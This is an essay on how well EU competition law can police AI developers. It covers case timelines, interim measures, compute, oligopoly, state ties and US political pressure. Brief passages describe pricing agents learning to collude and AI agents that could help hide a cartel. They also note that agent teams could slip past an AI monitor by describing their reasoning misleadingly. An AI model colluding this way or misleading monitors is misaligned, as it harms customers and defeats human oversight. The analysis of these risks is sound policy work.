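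A further paper by the two researchers, published in 2023, uses five variables and adds the DMA.

Each prediction assumes that everything else stays the same, which rarely happens. For example, a shortage of computing power should make enforcement easier, but faster AI progress, which makes enforcement harder, may cause the shortage. Hua and Belfield do not say how much weight each variable deserves, so their conclusion that enforcement stays strong in many scenarios is a matter of judgement.

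### How long a case takes

The prediction about speed is the easiest to test because competition cases have recorded dates. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) announced the investigation that became *Google Shopping*, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) describes the later steps.

| Step | Google Shopping | Meta and WhatsApp |
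|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 30 November 2010 | 4 December 2025 |
| First binding order | 27 June 2017, after 6 years and 7 months | 9 June 2026, after 6 months |
| First judgment | 10 November 2021 | Pending |
| Final judgment | 10 September 2024, after 13 years and 9 months | Pending |

The total for Google Shopping slightly exaggerates the problem. The 2017 decision gave Google 90 days to change its search results, and its appeals did not suspend that duty. The seven years in court mainly delayed certainty about the law. The Meta order came sooner partly because it is provisional, so the Commission did not yet have to prove an abuse.

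Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025) puts the average length of investigations into restrictive agreements and abuses of dominance at five years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 by the autumn of 2026, so the gap between generations fell from 29 months to little more than a year. At the current pace, OpenAI would release four or five generations during an average investigation.

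Ribera was already considering interim measures on the day the Meta case opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025). The Commission still had to set out its objections and hear Meta's reply, and it issued further objections after Meta replaced its ban with a fee. Rival assistants therefore faced the ban or the fee for nearly five months. Italy's authority was much quicker, ordering Meta to suspend the policy 70 days after Meta introduced it.

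The interim order may also expire before the investigation ends. It runs until June 2029, but an investigation of average length would last until December 2030, or until late 2029 on Kirkwood's lower estimate. Ribera said she hoped to decide the case before the order expires. If she cannot, Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to renew interim measures where necessary and appropriate.

Hua and Belfield warn that a company may make so much money before a decision that the breach is worthwhile despite the fine. Suppose a breach earns *g* a year for *T* years, and the company expects a fine *F* with probability *q*. Ignoring interest, the breach pays if

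*gT* > *qF*.

If *g* is €400 million, *q* is 50% and *F* is €2.4 billion, the expected fine is €1.2 billion and the breach becomes profitable after three years. If the investigation took as long as the one into Google Shopping, the company would gain about €2.6 billion from the breach before the decision. An interim order after six months would limit this gain to €200 million. In practice, the Commission increases fines for longer breaches, which helps deter them until the fine reaches the 10% ceiling.

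*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) mentions a report that Google earned back its €2.4 billion fine within two weeks. That shows how small the fine was for a company of Google's size. To tell whether the breach was profitable, one would also need to know how much Google earned by favouring its own shopping service.

Merger control is less vulnerable to delay because it has fixed deadlines. The DMA also gives the Commission six months to finish specification proceedings like those on Android. But Google has until August 2027 to comply with most of the Android decision, more than a year after the Commission adopted it, and developers can release a new generation of models in that time.

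If rival developers secretly agreed to hold back training for six months, the agreement would be over long before an average investigation ended. The Commission could still fine them afterwards, so the law would work mainly by deterring such agreements. Delay is also a problem for developers that want approval for a joint safety test, because they may replace the model before they get an answer.

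The prediction about speed has therefore been accurate for ordinary antitrust cases, but less accurate where the Commission can use interim measures, merger deadlines or the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

### Detecting what AI systems do

By late 2026, AI agents often work in teams and can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such agents could help a company conceal a cartel, as Hua and Belfield feared. There is no public case of this in AI development, but that is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because a well-hidden cartel would not become public. The main European cases about AI did not test whether regulators can detect hidden conduct, because Meta published its new terms for WhatsApp and anyone could see Google's AI summaries.

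Experiments show that pricing agents can keep prices high without being told to. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that undercut the others. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents based on large language models also arrived at high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

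If two developers' pricing agents exchange plans, the companies are responsible under Article 101. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee working under a company's direction. But if each agent only watches the other's public prices and adapts, there may be no agreement for Article 101 to prohibit, even if customers pay just as much. Legislators could not easily close this loophole without also forbidding companies to react to their rivals.

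Authorities often discover cartels because a member confesses. In 2016 the British competition authority fined Trod, a seller of posters on Amazon, for using repricing software to carry out an agreement with a rival, GB eye. GB eye had reported the arrangement and escaped a fine. A cartel run by AI agents would involve fewer people who might confess. But agents can leave detailed logs, which an authority can search if the company has kept them.

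The law on collecting such evidence is out of date. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) considers giving the Commission new powers to order companies to preserve information, inspect business records wherever they are stored, and summon people for questioning. Currently, the Commission can interview people only if they agree. Preservation orders would be especially useful in investigations involving AI agents, because companies may routinely delete the agents' logs within weeks. Under the DMA, the Commission can already demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms.

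Authorities can use AI themselves. *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (2020) described governments' early efforts as "sparse and spotty", but some experiments were already promising. In 2019 the economists Martin Huber and David Imhof reported that a machine-learning method correctly classified about 84% of Swiss construction tenders as rigged or honest.

A tool that correctly classifies 84% of both rigged and honest tenders can still produce mostly false alarms. If an authority applied it to 1,000 tenders, of which 50 were rigged, it would flag 42 of the rigged tenders and 152 (16%) of the 950 honest ones. Only about 22% of the 194 flagged tenders would be rigged. The authority could use the results to decide where to look first, but would need other evidence to prove a breach.

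AI could also help officials read the enormous files in digital cases, but some delays would remain because accused companies have the right to see the evidence and reply. The European Commission reports that disputes about which documents are confidential take a lot of time. It is considering giving a few of the companies' outside advisers access to the confidential file, which might save more time than using AI to read the files faster.

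### Whether computing power is easier to regulate

Computing power is scarce in 2026, as in the scenario that Hua and Belfield considered most favourable to enforcement. The Commission has responded by naming Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. The same day, Ribera called AI and cloud services enforcement priorities, according to Reuters' *AI and cloud services are priority, with more investigations coming* (2026).

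The cloud designations only partly support the prediction, because they relied in part on factors that are hard to measure, such as customers' dependence, and did not require the Commission to prove dominance. No Article 102 decision has yet tested whether computing power makes the market power of an AI developer or cloud company easier to prove.

Computing power is also harder to transfer than it looks. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 advanced chips, with 90,000 reserved for existing customers under long contracts. An order to treat new customers equally would at first affect only the other 10,000. The authority could make the company break its contracts, but that would take capacity from developers that had done nothing wrong. Selling a data centre is simpler in theory, but a small buyer would still need electricity, engineers and money for new chips.

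Hua and Belfield's three inputs are algorithms, computing power and data. The Commission's best-known AI interventions so far, concerning WhatsApp and Android, have been about access to users. The framework should also include distribution, because a developer with an excellent model and enough chips may still fail to reach customers.

### Teams of agents

Hua and Belfield compare a single goal-directed agent with Comprehensive AI Services, researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that each do a limited task. They expected authorities to find the specialised systems easier to monitor, because these communicate through clearly defined channels, and easier to divide among separate companies.

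The agent teams of 2026 combine features of both designs. One agent may write code, another test it and a third search for documents, but all three can be copies of the same model. A company that sold its testing agent would have to either give the buyer the underlying model or leave the buyer dependent on the company for it. Dividing the work among agents has therefore not made the company much easier to split.

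Monitoring has improved more, because agents usually exchange messages in ordinary language, but the amount of text is a problem. A team of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, which would produce 49,500 messages a day if each pair exchanged ten. Another AI system could search these messages for signs of collusion, but it could miss a plan if the agents described their reasons misleadingly or if the important reasoning took place inside the model.

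The prediction about remedies has therefore largely failed, and the evidence on monitoring is mixed. Hua and Belfield could fairly reply that today's teams are not true examples of Comprehensive AI Services, but that also means the essay's more favourable scenario has not arrived.

### A handful of leading developers

A few American companies lead in frontier models, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. This is close to the oligopoly of three to five companies that the essay treats as its middle case. As Hua and Belfield would expect, it is difficult to show that any one company dominates. Customers can compare several leading models, and many can use an open-weight model instead if they do not need the latest abilities.

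This leaves a gap in Article 102. Suppose a developer with 35% of sales threatens to cut off cloud customers that also buy from its closest rival. An EU authority would probably struggle to prove dominance, unless it could show that several developers held a dominant position together. Steptoe's *Achieving Monopoly Related to AI* explains that US law prohibits attempted monopolisation, which is anticompetitive conduct by a company that intends to monopolise a market and has a dangerous probability of succeeding. EU law has no direct equivalent. Article 101 might apply if customers accept an exclusive contract, but not if the developer simply refuses to deal with them.

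Some national laws partly fill the gap. Since 2021, German law has barred certain platforms with superior market power from hindering rivals' efforts to build a network of users, even before the platforms become dominant. The European Commission worries that differing national laws could fragment the internal market. One of its reform options would improve coordination between authorities. Another would end the current system, which allows stricter national rules on conduct by a company acting alone. Ending it without a replacement could make early action on AI harder.

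ICLE describes a debate about whether the Commission can read the DMA broadly enough to designate companies as gatekeepers solely because of their AI services, or whether legislators need to amend it.

The prediction about the number of companies has held for the model market. It is less useful for predicting what the Commission can do about AI overall, because the Commission has based action on the power that companies such as Meta already have in neighbouring markets. The number of AI developers alone would not have predicted the WhatsApp case.

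### Developers tied to governments

Governments and AI developers have grown closer. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. None of this gives the companies state immunity when they sell products to European customers, because having a government as a customer or shareholder does not make a company part of the state.

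The Commission's case against Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, shows how a government can make evidence harder to obtain. The Commission opened the case in September 2012 over Gazprom's conduct in Central and Eastern Europe. A week later, President Putin signed a decree requiring strategic companies to get official permission before giving information to foreign authorities. The Commission continued the case and accepted binding commitments from Gazprom in May 2018, without imposing a fine. State ownership did not remove Gazprom from the Commission's jurisdiction. China or the United States could place similar limits on an AI developer it considered important to national security.

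State ownership can bring more mergers under the Commission's review. In 2016 the Commission reviewed a nuclear energy venture between the French company EDF and China General Nuclear. It added the turnover of other Chinese state-owned energy companies to China General Nuclear's because it thought the state could coordinate them. A state-owned AI laboratory with hardly any sales of its own might meet the turnover thresholds for review in the same way.

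EU competition law is harder to apply to a state that builds advanced AI for its own use. In *FENIN* (2006), the Court of Justice held that Spain's health service was not acting as an undertaking when it bought medical supplies for free public care, because it was not using them to offer goods or services on a market. A government that bought most of the world's advanced chips for a military AI project could make the same argument, however much its purchases harmed other buyers. A foreign government could also claim immunity for its military activities.

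Hua and Belfield's prediction is therefore sound for state projects but has barely mattered for the private developers that lead the industry. Those developers' government ties threaten enforcement more by making the Commission reluctant to act than by removing its jurisdiction.

### Pressure from the United States

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, after hesitating because of US tariff threats, according to Zenner and Koomen. When it fined Google over advertising technology that September, Trump threatened a trade investigation. Zenner and Koomen also write that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of another Google fine, which the Commission's competition department had already prepared. More than 30 civil society organisations called this a capitulation.

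The pressure has not stopped enforcement. In 2026 the Commission fined Google under the DMA, ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp and designated the two American cloud services. But a delay can be valuable to a company even if it is eventually fined. The pressure may also affect which cases officials open, and outsiders cannot easily measure that effect.

American companies can benefit from European enforcement too. Ribera said that half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies. This weakens the claim that the case was protectionist, though it may not persuade a government that cares more about Meta than about start-ups.

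Companies also apply pressure directly. Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. The five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with the Commission. Hua and Belfield thought that great wealth from AI might lead to a public backlash or to capture of the authorities, and there are signs of both. Lobbying does not prove capture, since some meetings are about how to comply with complicated rules.

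The Commission's structure makes the problem worse because it enforces competition law while negotiating trade and security with the home governments of the companies it investigates. For EU digital rules in general, Zenner and Koomen propose creating a forum of existing regulators in 2027, then turning an existing executive agency into an enforcement agency during the 2028–2034 EU budget period. The new agency would be able to fine very large services and providers of general-purpose AI models.

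A separate agency would make it harder to give up a fine in exchange for lower tariffs. It might not help much with Articles 101 and 102, because the proposal is aimed at the EU's digital laws. Enforcement also involves a lot of discretion, and the *Meroni* case law limits how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to an agency. A simpler first step would be to require the competition commissioner to publish a reason whenever the Commission postpones a decision that officials have finished. This would make it more embarrassing to give in to pressure, though it would not remove the pressure.

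### Whether to act while markets are young

Some economists and lawyers think authorities should often hold back while AI markets are developing, because nobody knows which products or companies will succeed. *Balanced and Transparent Antitrust in the AI Space* (2024) accepts that authorities are much better prepared for AI than they were for online platforms a decade earlier, but stresses that AI's future is highly uncertain and that regulation will affect how the technology develops.

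An American case about messaging supports this caution. In January 2001 the Federal Communications Commission approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL not offer advanced instant messaging, such as video, over Time Warner's cable network until its service worked with rival ones. The regulator feared that AOL would otherwise dominate the next generation of messaging. By August 2003 AOL had lost ground to competitors, and the regulator removed the condition. The condition may have helped those competitors, but AOL's lead was less secure than it had seemed.

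Acting quickly also increases the risk of legal mistakes, because the authority has less time to find weaknesses in its case. The Commission investigated for more than six years before its *Google Shopping* decision, yet the General Court annulled part of it because the Commission had not shown even potential harm to competition in general search. Steptoe expects that Meta may dispute that the market for assistants is close to a tipping point, after which one company would have a lasting lead.

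Another objection is that the WhatsApp order may discourage companies from opening their products at all. Meta let rival assistants use its interface free of charge and then could not easily reverse that decision. The owner of the next popular app might keep it closed from the start, because a company that has never given outsiders access is less likely to be required to serve them. This risk is real, but companies also gain customers by opening their products, and the Commission can reduce the risk by allowing reasonable charges in its final decision.

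The main argument for acting early is that a market may tip before a case ends. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that slow, after-the-fact antitrust enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets. Ribera made much the same argument about WhatsApp and said past delays by competition authorities may have let dominant companies become entrenched.

A few years' delay in enforcement can matter because small monthly losses compound. Suppose exclusion from WhatsApp makes a small assistant lose 4% of its remaining users each month. It would have 78% of its original users after six months but only 9% after five years. A real company would probably close well before then, because investors would see where it was heading. If the assistant lost only 0.5% a month, it would still have 74% of its users after five years, and waiting for a full investigation would be much more reasonable.

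The argument for an early order therefore depends on evidence of how quickly rivals are losing users, data or investment, and on how easily the authority can reverse a mistake. Letting Meta charge for access again would be simple, but it would hurt start-ups that had relied on free access. The Commission has good reason to move early with orders it can easily reverse, and to wait for a full investigation before it forces a sale or makes a company hand over model weights.

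Authorities may not issue early orders, known as interim measures, more often even if the law makes it easier. Hanke, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, points out that relaxed standards in Germany did not necessarily lead to greater use of them. Officials may prefer to negotiate commitments, which companies are less likely to challenge in court. The European Commission is considering a deadline for companies to offer commitments, so that negotiations do not cause further delay.
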